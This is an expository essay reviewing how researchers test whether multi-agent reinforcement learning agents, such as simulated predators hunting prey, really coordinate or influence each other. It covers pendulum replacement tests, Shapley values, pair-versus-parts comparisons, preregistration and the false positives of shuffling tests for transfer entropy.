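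Prey are harder to account for than temperature for two reasons. First, a shared cause that controls both records strongly enough can make them appear to influence each other, and a Chaser does little except follow the prey. Second, prey react to predators, whereas sea temperature does not react to sardines. If predator A makes the prey turn and predator B follows the prey, A has influenced B, but only through the prey. Sugihara and colleagues count such indirect links as causal. *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* adds time lags to the method to help separate strong one-way effects and indirect chains from direct mutual influence, but Barton and colleagues did not report using lags.

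Instead, they made one predator move according to the physics of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) during the tests. This predator no longer pursued the prey, so the prey could not be driving both its movements and its teammates'. If the teammates' paths still contained traces of its movements, the predator must have influenced them in some way.

### The best team showed little influence

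| Team | Mean reward | Influence of the pendulum predator on its teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Springs | 4.29 | Strong |
| Trained predators | 13.70 | Barely more than for the Chasers |

Barton and colleagues describe these rewards as "log scaled", probably by mistake. If they were natural logarithms, the trained team would have earned about 140,000 times as much as the Chasers and averaged about 445 points per time step over a 2,000-step episode. They write that the trained team earned roughly ten times as much, which is closer to 7.4, the ratio of the reported rewards. The ranking is the same either way.

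Another weakness in the comparison of rewards is that the prey apparently trained separately against each kind of team, as in the simulations by Tsutsui et al. The ten test episodes for each team varied only the starting positions, so the results for the trained predators probably come from a single training run.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that reward is a poor guide to influence, since the team with the most influence earned less than a third of the highest team's reward. It is weaker evidence that the trained predators were not coordinating. Barton and colleagues say in their introduction that the algorithm "does not exhibit coordinated behavior", but in their discussion they say only that they did not find strong evidence of coordination.

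### Should a good partner respond to a pendulum?

The trained predators had learned to hunt with teammates that were also hunting. Suppose each had learned to cover whichever side of the prey its teammates left open. If one teammate starts swinging around without regard to the prey, the other two may do best to ignore it and hunt as a pair. They would then show little influence in this test, even if they constantly adjusted to each other in ordinary hunts. Some elephants in the rope-pulling experiments did something similar when they stopped pulling because their partner had no rope.

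The spring formula ties a predator to its teammate whatever the teammate does, even when the teammate is useless. The positive case therefore shows that cross mapping can detect strong, constant coupling, but not that it would detect a predator that adjusts to its partner only when this helps. The method might miss a blocker that makes one well-timed move per hunt. Barton and colleagues could have tested its sensitivity by weakening the springs in stages until it no longer detected the coupling.

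A trained predator might also behave in ways not seen in normal hunts when it meets a teammate unlike any in training. *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory, reports a similar change in trained prey when scripted pursuers replaced all three trained ones. The prey circled at an average radius of 0.75 to 0.85 with its usual pursuers and 0.5 to 0.55 with the scripted ones, in an area extending one unit from the center in each direction.

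The pendulum test also doesn't rule out influence through the prey, since the prey may swerve to avoid the pendulum predator and draw the other predators after it. Apart from collisions, a Chaser can respond to a teammate only through the prey, and the Chasers' influence score was about zero, so influence through the prey was probably small in their hunts. But the trained team's prey had learned separately and may have reacted more, which could explain the slight influence that Barton and colleagues found.

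Predators' influence on each other through the prey could be part of their teamwork. Atif and colleagues point out that agents can coordinate by reacting to changes each other has made in their surroundings, even though their moves look unrelated. If one predator drives the prey toward another that has learned to expect this, a test designed to exclude the prey could miss this cooperation.

### Changing only what a predator perceives

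The laboratory later developed a test that avoids most of these problems. In *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination*, Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher (2024) recorded ordinary hunts by three predators trained with MADDPG. At each time step, they changed only one teammate's position in a predator's input and compared the action the predator would then choose with the one it had chosen. For each predator, they tried five sizes of shift in three directions for each of its two teammates, or 30 variations per time step. They discarded any that would have put the teammate outside the area.

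Like the replay test suggested for the simulated blocker, this rules out influence through the prey, and the teammate is still hunting. According to Sharma and colleagues, earlier work with this algorithm, including the study that introduced this test, shows that teammates significantly influence each other's actions. I would give this more weight than the pendulum result in judging whether trained predators respond to one another.

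A predator's response to a change in its teammate's position is not enough to show that they coordinate, because an untrained network with random settings would also tend to change its output when its input changed. Researchers need to know whether the trained predator's response is larger or more useful than that. They could test its usefulness directly by running hunts in which a predator always receives a false position for its teammate. If the team did just as well, the responses would not be helping. Percentage changes in speed can also mislead, because a tiny change looks enormous when the original speed was close to zero. Zaroukian and colleagues deal with this by removing outliers.

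The training method may also matter. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports up to 0.375 bits of influence per time step among pursuers trained with its own strategy, compared with at most 0.15 for its baseline methods. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Barton and colleagues' result therefore may not apply to trained predators in general.

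Barton, Waytowich and Asher later proposed rewarding agents during training for influencing each other, in *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (2018). They expected that maximizing influence would probably make agents oscillate in response to one another and ignore the task. Two such predators would score well on cross mapping without catching any prey.

### Choosing a replacement

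A pendulum is only one possible replacement, and different replacements answer different questions.

| Replacement | What a drop in success could show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No teammate, or one that stands still | The team needs another active member | There are fewer hunters, whether or not they coordinate |
| Random moves | The teammate's choice of actions matters | The random teammate hunts badly or gets in the way |
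| A scripted teammate | The others depend on how the original teammate behaved | The script is a poor hunter, or its behavior is unfamiliar |
| A teammate from another training run | The original team had habits that fit together | The newcomer is less skilled |

Removing an artificial teammate completely can be difficult. A trained network usually takes a fixed set of inputs, so the experimenter must still enter some position for the missing teammate. Using a teammate that stands still is simpler, but it may block the prey's path.

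Even when a teammate from another training run is as skilled as the original, a drop in success after the swap does not show that the predators were responding to each other. Suppose predator 1 always goes left and predator 2 always goes right in one run, and they do the opposite in another. If the experimenter pairs predator 1 from the first run with predator 2 from the second, both go left and the prey escapes on the right. Success falls sharply, although none of these predators ever paid attention to a partner. A predator that did watch its partner would take the open side, so success might fall very little.

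A small loss in performance does not prove that the predators adjusted to the new teammate either. Chasers can be swapped between teams with no loss because they never depended on their teammates' habits. To tell whether a predator is adjusting, the researcher has to check whether it changes sides when the newcomer does.

Training with varied teammates would make replacements more familiar. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), the program draws a new team at the start of each episode, combining agents it controls with others it doesn't. The paper's predator task gives the main reward only when at least two of the three predators touch the prey at once, so a good hunter cannot earn it alone.

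### Averaging over removals with the Shapley value

In a team of three or more, an agent's importance may depend on who else is missing. A second blocker may look useless until the first one is gone. The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for this by considering every possible order in which the agents could join the team one at a time. An agent's Shapley value is the average increase in the team's score when it joins, taken across all those orders.

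With two agents there are only two orders. If *v* is the score of a given group, and a group with no active members scores zero, then:

A's value = ½ × *v*(A alone) + ½ × [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B alone)]

Suppose A scores 30 points alone, B scores 10 alone and the two together score 60. A adds 30 if it joins first and 50 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 40. B adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The values always add up to the full team's score, here 60.

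Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, applied Shapley values to trained agents. The number of possible groups doubles with each extra agent, so they estimated the values from random samples of groups. In a game with three predators and a faster prey, 1,000 samples per predator gave estimates within about 5% of the exact values on average. The predators were equally fast, but those that made more catches had higher Shapley values.

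An agent's value also depends on what replaces it. Heuillet and colleagues tried replacing a missing agent with one that did nothing, one that moved at random and one that copied the actions of another trained agent. In Harvest, a game in which agents gather apples without stripping the trees, switching from the agent that did nothing to the one that copied changed an agent's value by an average of 73.1 points, while the whole team scored only about 450. The researchers preferred the agent that did nothing, because moving replacements could damage the trees.

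### A large contribution is not yet coordination

The Shapley value cannot show whether agents work better together, because very different teams can have the same Shapley values. The first row below repeats the example above, and the other two are also hypothetical.

| A alone | B alone | Together | A's value | B's value | Together minus the two solo scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
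| 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 20 | −20 |

The agents in the first pair do better together, those in the second have no effect on each other, and those in the third hinder each other. In all three pairs, A's value is 40 and B's is 20.

When Heuillet and colleagues gave the three predators different speeds, the fastest had the highest Shapley value. But it was faster than the prey, so it may have been able to catch the prey without help. In Harvest, five of the six agents had nearly equal values, while the sixth contributed almost nothing and the team did just as well without it. Heuillet and colleagues concluded from the team's score and the near-equal values that the agents were "actually cooperating with each other". But five agents that each picked apples in their own part of the map would also have nearly equal values.

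The last column of the table is more informative, and Atif and colleagues use a related measure to test whether a pair outperforms its individual members. But even an agent whose contribution depends on its teammates may not be responding to them. Sharma and colleagues scripted two kinds of pursuer, Chasers and Interceptors, that both ignore their teammates. Interceptors head for the point where they can cut the prey off. Three Chasers touched the prey 144 times in 1,000 episodes. Replacing one of them with an Interceptor added 763 touches, replacing a second added 202, and replacing the third added 268. The value of an Interceptor therefore depended heavily on its teammates, although no pursuer adjusted to any other.

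## Predators that caught prey together without coordinating

Atif and colleagues applied seven measures of teamwork to the same trained predators, because any single measure can mislead. They decided beforehand which combination of results would count as coordination. On the smaller of their two grids, the predators often reached the prey together but seldom caught more as a pair than their separate abilities would predict.

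### Two predators and two prey on a grid

Two predators chase two prey on a grid of 5 by 5 or 8 by 8 cells with a few obstacles. At each step, every agent moves in one of four directions or stays put. Agents can share a cell, and a predator captures a prey by ending a step in the same cell. Captured prey stay in play, and the episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. One predator can capture a prey alone, so the game allows teamwork but does not require it.

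Atif and colleagues varied the agents' speed and stamina across six settings. The predators were faster than the prey, slower, or equally fast, and the faster side could cover two cells per step while the other covered only one. Stamina was either unlimited or limited to five units, which an agent used up by moving and recovered by resting.

Every agent learned by filling in a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each arrangement of the four agents. The study compared two methods:

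- An independent learner has its own table for its own five actions, and learns from its own reward.
- Central learners share one table for the 25 possible combinations of their two actions, and learn from the team's total reward.

Central learning might help agents coordinate, because the table represents what the pair does together. To test this, Atif and colleagues used each method for the predators and for the prey. This gave four pairings, which they tested in six settings, for 24 combinations on each grid. They trained ten runs of each combination for 200,000 episodes, then switched off learning and replayed 500 episodes per run to measure coordination.

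The predators did learn to hunt. On the small grid, they caught randomly moving prey 1.8 to 2.9 times as fast as random predators did.

### Seven measures, and how each can mislead

| Measure | What it records | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up | How often the predators have different nearest prey | They happen to be near different prey |
| Catching together | The share of captures with both predators within one step of the caught prey | Both chase whichever prey is nearest |
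| Flanking | How often the predators are on opposite sides of a prey when both are one or two steps from it | They arrive from different directions by chance |
| Move dependence | How much one predator's move reveals about the other's in the same situation | Both react to the same thing |
| Partner swap | The extra time captures take with a random partner or one from another run | The new partner is a worse hunter |
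| Pair beats its parts | Whether the pair captures more than its members' separate contributions predict | Prey fleeing one predator run into the other |
| Prey spacing | How far apart the two prey stay | The prey are escaping different predators |

Atif and colleagues compared the trained predators with random ones facing the same trained prey, to avoid mistaking a weakness of the prey for teamwork. They counted a pair as coordinated only if it did better than its members did separately and also caught prey together or flanked them more often than random predators did.

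*Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) also recommends interpreting several measures together. In its example, agents that rarely get in each other's way may be coordinating well or just doing very little.

### Does the pair beat its parts?

Let *R* be the number of captures per step. For trained predators A and B, the test is:

pair's gain = *R*(A, B) − *R*(A, random) − *R*(random, B) + *R*(random, random)

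The two middle terms measure what each trained predator achieves with a random partner. Random predators also make some captures, and subtracting both middle terms removes those captures twice, so the last term adds them back.

Suppose predator A makes 0.05 captures per step, B makes 0.04 and a random predator makes 0.01, whoever their partners are. Then A and B together make 0.09, A and a random predator make 0.06, B and a random predator make 0.05, and two random predators make 0.02. The pair's gain is 0.09 − 0.06 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0. A and B catch far more than two random predators, but only because each is a better hunter.

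If A and B instead make 0.12 captures per step together and the other three figures stay the same, the gain is 0.12 − 0.06 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.03. A quarter of their captures then depend on the two hunting together.

This test is better than just replacing a partner with a random one, because it accounts for the random partner being a poor hunter. But a positive gain does not show how the two predators helped each other, since a predator that chased only the nearest prey could still drive it into its partner's path.

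Epidemiologists use the same calculation to test whether two causes of disease do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies it to lung cancer. The risk was 4.5% for smokers exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for other smokers, 0.67% for non-smokers exposed to asbestos and 0.11% for people with neither exposure. The result is positive, about 3 percentage points. But smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so multiplying the two effects would predict a 53-fold increase for people with both exposures, and the actual increase was 41-fold. The sign of the result therefore depends on whether we expect separate effects to add or to multiply.

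### Why the sum doesn't work for success probabilities

When predators hunt independently, their captures per step can be added together. This works because a capture in this game does not remove the prey, so the other predator still has just as much to catch.

The probability of at least one capture in a hunt does not add up in this way, which is why the independence baseline rises less with each extra hunter. For two independent predators that may differ in skill, Sentis and Boukal (2018), in *On the use of functional responses to quantify emergent multiple predator effects*, give the usual formula as the sum of their probabilities minus the product. Suppose that A succeeds in 50% of hunts, B in 40% and a random predator in 10%. If they hunt independently, the four success rates are:

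- A and B: 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.20 = 0.70
- A and a random predator: 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55
- B and a random predator: 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.46
- Two random predators: 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19

The test gives 0.70 − 0.55 − 0.46 + 0.19 = −0.12, which would wrongly suggest that A and B hinder each other. In general, if *a*, *b* and *r* are the probabilities for A, B and a random predator, independent hunters score −(*a* − *r*)(*b* − *r*). This is negative whenever both trained predators are better than random, and it falls further as they improve.

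Failure rates avoid this problem because they multiply when hunters are independent. Here, 0.30 × 0.81 equals 0.45 × 0.54, as expected. *Hemigrapsus sanguineus in Long Island salt marshes*, a study of two crab species that eat mussels, applies the same idea to the logarithm of prey survival, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

Hubel, Myatt and colleagues (2016), in *Additive opportunistic capture explains group hunting benefits in African wild dogs*, put tracking collars on all six adults of a pack in Botswana. Each dog made a kill in 15.5% of its chases. Group chases succeeded more often when more dogs ran, but their success rate did not exceed the individual rate multiplied by the number of dogs. For five dogs, that limit is about 78%. But a group chase counted as a success if at least one dog made a kill, so five dogs hunting independently should succeed only 1 − 0.845⁵,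 or 57%, of the time. A pack could therefore do better than independent hunters and still stay below 78%.

The dogs' movements are better evidence that they hunted independently. In 40% of the chases by three or more dogs, most or all of them ran in different directions. In the rest, they ran in roughly the same direction, but Hubel and colleagues saw no clear sign that they took different roles.

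### Predictions fixed before measurement

Seven measures in each of 24 combinations give at least 168 chances to find apparent teamwork. If the predators were not coordinating and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about eight tests would still come out positive. A researcher who reported only those eight would make a convincing but false case for cooperation.

Atif and colleagues wrote down and time-stamped 12 predictions and the rules for judging them before they measured coordination in any trained agents. An effect counted only if it went in the same direction in at least eight of the ten runs, passed a statistical test and reached a minimum size. A script then marked each prediction as supported, refuted or not supported.

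*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should fix their predictions in advance even when an experiment takes seconds and costs a dollar, because a researcher who can cheaply try another configuration can keep going until one works, and readers will never see the failures. Some researchers disagree and think that fixing predictions is pointless for such experiments.

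The evidence that fixing predictions makes results more honest is mixed. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar non-preregistered studies and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered ones. They cite another comparison in which 44% of results were positive when reviewers had assessed the plans before data collection, against 96% in ordinary publications. Having reviewers assess a plan may therefore matter more than registering it in advance.

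The predictions do not seem to have influenced the results. Of the 11 predictions that Atif and colleagues assessed for the small grid, only three were fully supported and five were refuted. They left out the twelfth, which concerned the larger grid after a different amount of training. They had probably seen the capture times when they wrote the predictions, because in one they try to explain a change in which method was faster. If so, their predictions about capture speed are less impressive, but they would not have known from the capture times how often the predators flanked.

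### Arriving together from the same side

On the small grid, trained predators caught prey together more often than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations. The largest difference was 42 percentage points. An observer who recorded only how many predators were near each capture would probably conclude that they were hunting as a team.

But the learned predators flanked less often than random predators in 21 combinations, mostly because they approached from the same side. The pair outperformed its individual members in only two combinations. Atif and colleagues point out that two predators would produce this pattern if each chased the nearest prey, which is co-presence rather than cooperation.

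The reward may also have encouraged crowding. A predator earned 100 points only if it was in the same cell as a captured prey, and if two predators were there, each earned 100. A predator that waited on the far side to cut off an escape earned nothing unless it was also in that cell for the capture.

In both cases that met the definition of coordination, predators trained as independent learners hunted centrally trained prey with unlimited stamina. The pair gained 0.009 captures per step when the predators were faster and 0.023 when the prey were faster. These two cases were enough to refute the study's main prediction that trained predators would coordinate little, whatever their training method.

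Atif and colleagues call both cases fragile. The stronger reason for doubt is that the gains disappeared when the agents always took their best move, instead of moving at random 10% of the time as they had at the end of training. Atif and colleagues base their view partly on the fact that both cases only just passed the statistical test, which is a weak reason because no result could have passed by more. The gains appeared in all ten runs, but with ten runs the smallest probability the test can give is about 0.002, and correcting for 24 comparisons raises it to 0.047, just below the limit of 0.05.

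A pair that beat its parts in nine runs out of ten would have failed this strict test, so the study may have missed some real but less consistent gains among the other 22 combinations.

### When two predators follow one plan

The central learners coordinated no more than the independent ones. On the small grid, they caught prey together less often in all 12 comparisons, by 5 to 21 percentage points. They were also generally slower at catching prey.

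This may be because each central learner chose its actions by averaging the shared table over everything its partner might do, as if the partner moved at random. Suppose the table gives a value of 6 when both predators rush at the prey, 10 when one rushes and the other flanks, and 0 when both flank. For each predator, rushing averages 8 and flanking averages 5. Both therefore rush, and the team gets 6, even though the table shows it would get 10 if one of them flanked.

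Atif and colleagues also tried having both predators take the best combination of actions in the table. When the prey were faster and stamina was unlimited, this cut the time for two captures from 40.8 steps to 23.7, a 42% reduction that held in all ten runs. The predators also did better together than individually, and they flanked more often.

Two captures in 40.8 steps is about 0.049 captures per step, and two in 23.7 is about 0.084. The 0.035 difference matches the increase in the pair's gain that Atif and colleagues report. The two figures come from different episodes, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that nearly all of the improvement came from hunting together rather than better individual hunting.

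Yet these predators did not meet the full definition of coordination, because a check after the main analysis found that they caught prey together no more often than random predators did. Their extra flanking was presumably measured against the ordinary central learners, since flanking more than random predators would have met the definition.

This definition of catching prey together may be too narrow. It requires both predators to be within one step of the prey, but a predator could help from farther away by blocking the escape of a prey that moves two cells at a time. The pair's gain is stronger evidence that the predators were working together than the missing joint captures are that they were not. However, both predators followed one table, so they were more like a single player moving two pieces than two hunters that had learned to watch each other.

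This behavior helped little or not at all in the other small-grid settings. With faster predators and limited stamina, it made captures take 5.7 steps longer.

### Do slower predators coordinate more?

Atif and colleagues predicted that predators would coordinate more when they were slower than the prey, because Tsutsui et al. had found the largest benefit from hunting together in that condition. But relative to random predators, the trained ones caught prey together least often when they were slower, more often when they were faster, and most often at equal speed. This order held in all eight combinations of pairing and stamina. Atif and colleagues also expected limited stamina to encourage coordination, but it reduced catching together in 11 of 12 comparisons.

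The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Tsutsui et al. mainly compared groups' success with the independence baseline, whereas these figures measure whether both predators were close to a capture. The pair's gain is more consistent with Tsutsui et al.'s result. In the two combinations that passed, the gain was larger with faster prey, and the shared plan clearly helped only with faster prey.

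A slow predator may not learn to use a partner, even though it probably has more to gain from one. To learn to flank, it has to practice a maneuver that works only if the partner does its part, and fast prey may give the predators fewer chances to discover it.

### The larger grid and the habit of moving right

Atif and colleagues found no coordination on the 8 by 8 grid. Trained predators did not pass the test for catching together, flanking or beating their parts in any of the 24 combinations. The researchers had made no predictions about coordination on this grid with this amount of training, so they treat these results as exploratory.

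The predators had also learned much less on the larger grid. They caught random prey only 1.14 to 1.45 times as fast as random predators did. The agents can be arranged in about 11.3 million ways on this grid, compared with 280,000 on the small one, and the predators had seen only about half of the 11.3 million, many just once. This result is therefore weak evidence about what they would do with enough practice. The shared plan made the predators 6% to 15% slower here, but they had too little practice with it as well. In 80% to 94% of the situations they met, they had never tried the combination of actions that their table rated best.

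An action can have the highest estimate without ever being tried, because every estimate starts at zero and most rewards are negative. The estimates for actions an agent tries tend to fall below zero, which leaves the untried actions tied for the highest. A common way to break the tie is to take the first action in the list, which in this game was a move to the right.

Two predators that broke ties by always taking the first action would often both go right in an unfamiliar situation, so they moved more alike than predators that broke ties at random. The dependence between their moves was higher in all 12 combinations of learning method and setting, but they never passed the tests for catching prey together or outperforming their parts.

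This dependence arises because the habit operates only some of the time. If both predators always went right, seeing one move would reveal nothing new about the other. Suppose half of the situations are unfamiliar, and in those both predators go right. In the other half, each independently goes left or right with equal probability. Each predator then goes right 75% of the time. But when one goes right, the situation is more likely to be unfamiliar, so the chance that the other also goes right rises to 83%. When one goes left, that chance falls to 50%. The dependence is about 0.07 bits, more than the 0.05 bits that Atif and colleagues set as their minimum, even though neither predator responds to the other.

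This is spurious dependence, and swapping in a partner from another training run might not expose it. Retraining from scratch usually removes a learned habit, but this one comes from the order of a list in the program, so partners from other runs would have it too. The better check is to break ties at random and see whether the dependence falls.

Always taking the first action in a tie can also distort a comparison of success. When independent learners did this and central learners broke ties at random, games between independent learners ended sooner in five of the six settings on the larger grid. When both methods broke ties at random, games between central learners ended sooner in five of the six. Most of the effect came from how the prey broke ties, which alone changed capture times by 6 to 16 steps in five settings.

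### A game that did not require teamwork

The study's clearest limitation is that a predator never needed a partner to catch prey. The results show that trained predators can crowd around prey without coordinating, but not that the same learning methods would fail in a task that an agent can't complete alone, such as the loose rope task. Atif and colleagues built a version of the predator task in which each capture needs two predators, but did not run it.

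The experiments also covered only small teams that stored their estimates in tables. A neural network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, so it might learn to work as a team with less experience. Exact ties between estimates are rare in neural networks, which makes the habit of moving right less likely, but other shared habits could have the same effect.

Comparing trained predators with random ones could miss some teamwork. Random predators often end up on opposite sides of the prey by chance, so a trained pair that flanks deliberately may not flank more often than a random pair. A more informative test would check whether each flanking position blocked a route the prey would otherwise have taken.

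None of the seven measures directly tests whether one predator responds to the other. The replay test suggested for the simulated blocker would be even easier here, because an experimenter could look up in the table whether a predator's best action changes when only its partner's cell changes. The small grid would suit this test better, because the predators had visited 92% to 99% of its possible arrangements. The experimenter would need to ignore changes between actions with almost equal estimates, because those could be accidents of training.

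## Agents that never met but seem to influence each other

Researchers can't always look up an agent's policy or replay its decisions. Often they have only a record of what two agents did, and must judge from it whether one influenced the other. A common cause, a common trend or chance may make it look as if there was influence when there was none.

A common cause, such as prey that two predators are both following, can even look like one-way influence. If a noise reaches agent A a second before agent B, A's reaction will predict B's, although neither has noticed the other.

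In *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, Yuan and Shou (2022) illustrate a shared trend with yeast and bacteria growing in separate cultures. Both populations increase, so their densities are correlated.

Records over time are more likely than most other data to correlate by chance, because each value tends to stay close to the one before. Yuan and Shou simulated pairs of unconnected islands whose populations rose and fell at random. A common statistical test should have found a significant correlation in 5% of pairs, but it found one in 30% to 92%, depending on how the populations changed. A long record of two agents may therefore contain much less evidence than the same number of independent observations.

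### Influence as better prediction

Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy, which measures how much A's past improves a prediction of B's next action, beyond what B's own past already provides. In the simplest version, each agent's "past" is just its latest action:

transfer entropy from A to B = Σ *p*(*b′*, *b*, *a*) × log₂ [*p*(*b′* | *b*, *a*) ÷ *p*(*b′* | *b*)]

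*a* and *b* are A's and B's latest actions, and *b′* is B's next action. The top of the fraction is the probability of B's next action given both latest actions, and the bottom is its probability given only B's latest action. The sum covers every combination of the three actions, each weighted by how often it occurs.

If knowing A's action never changes the prediction, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the transfer entropy are both 0. If A chooses left or right by tossing a coin and B always copies A's last choice, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from A to B and 0 from B to A.

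A better prediction doesn't prove influence. Schreiber applied the measure to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping person with apnea and found more information passing from heart rate to breathing than the other way, but noted that both could be responding to something else.

### The shuffling test

Transfer entropy calculated from a limited record is rarely exactly zero, so researchers need to know how large a value could arise by chance. The usual test works like this:

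1. Calculate the transfer entropy from A to B.
2. Put A's actions in a random order, leave B's alone, and calculate it again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 200 times.
4. Report influence if no more than nine of the shuffled records give a value as high as the real one.

If A's actions could equally well have come in any order, the real record is equally likely to take any rank among the 201 orderings. It will rank in the top ten about 5% of the time (10 ÷ 201), which is the test's false-positive rate.

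A learning agent's actions could not have come in just any order, because most learners explore by trying many random actions at first and fewer later.

Suppose A and B are learning in separate games. Each cooperates in 50% of rounds during the first half of training and 10% during the second, and rounds within each half are independent. An observer lines up the two records and tries to predict B's next move.

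| B's latest action | Chance that B cooperates next | If A just cooperated | If A just defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 43% | 48% | 39% |
| Defected | 24% | 39% | 19% |

A's action helps predict B's because it indicates how far training has progressed. If A has just cooperated, training is probably still in its early stages, when B also cooperates more. The transfer entropy from A to B is about 0.02 bits.

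Shuffling A's whole record spreads its cooperation evenly over the run, so its actions no longer indicate how far the run has progressed. The transfer entropy falls almost to zero, below the value for the real record, and the test result is positive for influence. A's record does help to predict B's, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that A affected B.

### Testing 2,000 pairs that could not interact

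Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens with trained agents. They used two games:

- In a social dilemma, agents repeatedly choose whether to contribute to a common good, and see only how many cooperated in the previous round. Each run had one learner and a partner that always defected.
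- In a coordination race, agents move along a corridor, and their payoff depends on how many arrive together. Each run had four learners.

Every run lasted 12,000 rounds. The agents explored all the time at first, but only 2% of the time by round 7,823. Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the experiment 100 times for each game, with six separate training runs each time. From each set of six runs they drew 20 pairs of agents, with the two agents in each pair coming from different runs. This gave 2,000 pairs per game in which the true influence was zero.

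The standard shuffling test reported influence in all 2,000 pairs from the social dilemma and in 1,999 from the coordination race (99.95%).

Ignoring weak links would not solve the problem, because the false links in the social dilemma overlapped in strength with links between agents that had played together. The false links had a median strength of 0.012 bits, and a cutoff high enough to remove all of them would also have discarded 21.7% of the real ones.

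Papadopoulos and Psannis then varied the conditions to find the cause. When each agent's exploration declined at its own rate, the test still flagged every pair, so agents do not need to change in step to trigger a false positive. When exploration stayed at 2% throughout, the false-positive rate fell to 23.5%. The remaining false positives probably come from learning itself, which also changes how an agent behaves over time.

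The clearest evidence came from an experiment without agents. The researchers generated random sequences of ones and zeros in which ones became rarer over time, and the test flagged all 2,000 pairs. When they kept the overall share of ones the same but removed the trend, it flagged 5.8% of pairs. It also flagged every pair in which ones became more common in one sequence and rarer in the other, because either trend tracks the passage of time.

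### Repairing the test

The simplest fix is to discard the early training period. Papadopoulos and Psannis kept only rounds 8,000 to 12,000, after exploration had leveled off. This reduced the false-positive rate to 3.05% in the social dilemma, but only to 11.8% in the coordination race. With the early rounds discarded, the test was almost useless in the coordination race because it was positive for 12.5% of pairs that had trained together and about 11% of pairs that had never met.

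A second repair keeps the whole record but divides it into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffles A's actions only within each block. In the two-learner example, shuffling within each half of training would leave A's cooperation common in the first half and rare in the second. A's shuffled actions would still indicate which half a round came from and give about 0.02 bits, so the real record would no longer score noticeably higher than the shuffled ones. If B did respond to A's latest action, the shuffle would still break that link, because it changes the order of individual rounds.

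A third repair is to change the test by conditioning on training time, so that it measures whether A's action improves the prediction when the round's block is already known. Papadopoulos and Psannis combined this with shuffling within blocks.

Shifting A's whole record in time, with the end wrapping around to the beginning, does not work because it preserves A's trend but moves it to the wrong place in the run. In the example, a shift of a quarter of the run splits A's frequent cooperation equally between the early and late halves of B's record, so A's actions no longer indicate which half B is in. The transfer entropy falls to zero, and the real record stands out just as it did after ordinary shuffling.

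The table shows how often each version of the test reported influence between agents that never met. A sound test would do so about 5% of the time.

| Version of the test | Social dilemma, one learner | Coordination race, four learners | Social dilemma, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole record | 100% | 99.95% | – |
| Shift the whole record | 100% | 98.2% | – |
| Discard early training | 3.05% | 11.80% | 8.20% |
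| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |
| Condition on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |

Shuffling within blocks was the only repair that worked in both of the original games. But the games also had different numbers of learners, and after a reviewer asked about this, Papadopoulos and Psannis ran the social dilemma with four learners. Every repair then produced too many false positives. Most of the apparent difference between the games came from the number of agents learning.

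Runs with several learners may be harder because the agents keep adapting to one another after exploration levels off. In a test for drift, 95.7% of the learners' late records were stable in the social dilemma with one learner, but only 43.7% were stable with four. Continued adaptation can't be the full explanation, because shuffling within blocks worked well in the coordination race, where only 56.8% of late records were stable.

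The block method also requires behavior to be nearly constant within each block. When Papadopoulos and Psannis generated sequences that changed quickly inside the blocks, the method's false-positive rate rose to 31.75%. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume it works for their own agents. They can check by pairing agents from separate runs and counting how often the test detects influence.

### Can the repaired tests find real influence?

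Papadopoulos and Psannis also checked whether the test detects influence when it is present, since a test that never reported influence would have no false positives. They paired agents from separate runs of the social dilemma and rewrote one agent's record so that it copied the other's previous action in a fixed share of rounds.

| Rounds copied | Shuffle the whole record | Discard early training | Condition on training time | Shuffle within blocks |
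|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 4% | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 8% | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

The standard test was positive whether or not a link existed, so its perfect detection rate is uninformative. Shuffling within blocks was the best fix. With 4% copying, it found 82.5% of the links, compared with 58.0% for conditioning on training time. In the coordination race, the figures were 89.0% and 61.0%.

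These figures come from only 200 pairs at each level, but the two methods analyzed the same pairs and the gap is large. With 2% copying, every method missed most of the links, so a negative result after 12,000 rounds doesn't show that two agents are independent.

The ranking also depends on how quickly the influence acts. In another experiment, learners played the same game with agents that ignored everything they saw and cooperated less over time. These agents could influence the learners only through this slow decline. Discarding early training detected the influence in 57.5% of pairs, while shuffling within blocks detected it in 43.2%. Shuffling within blocks treats slow changes as background drift, so it can also miss slow influence.

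### Comparing real pairs with invented ones

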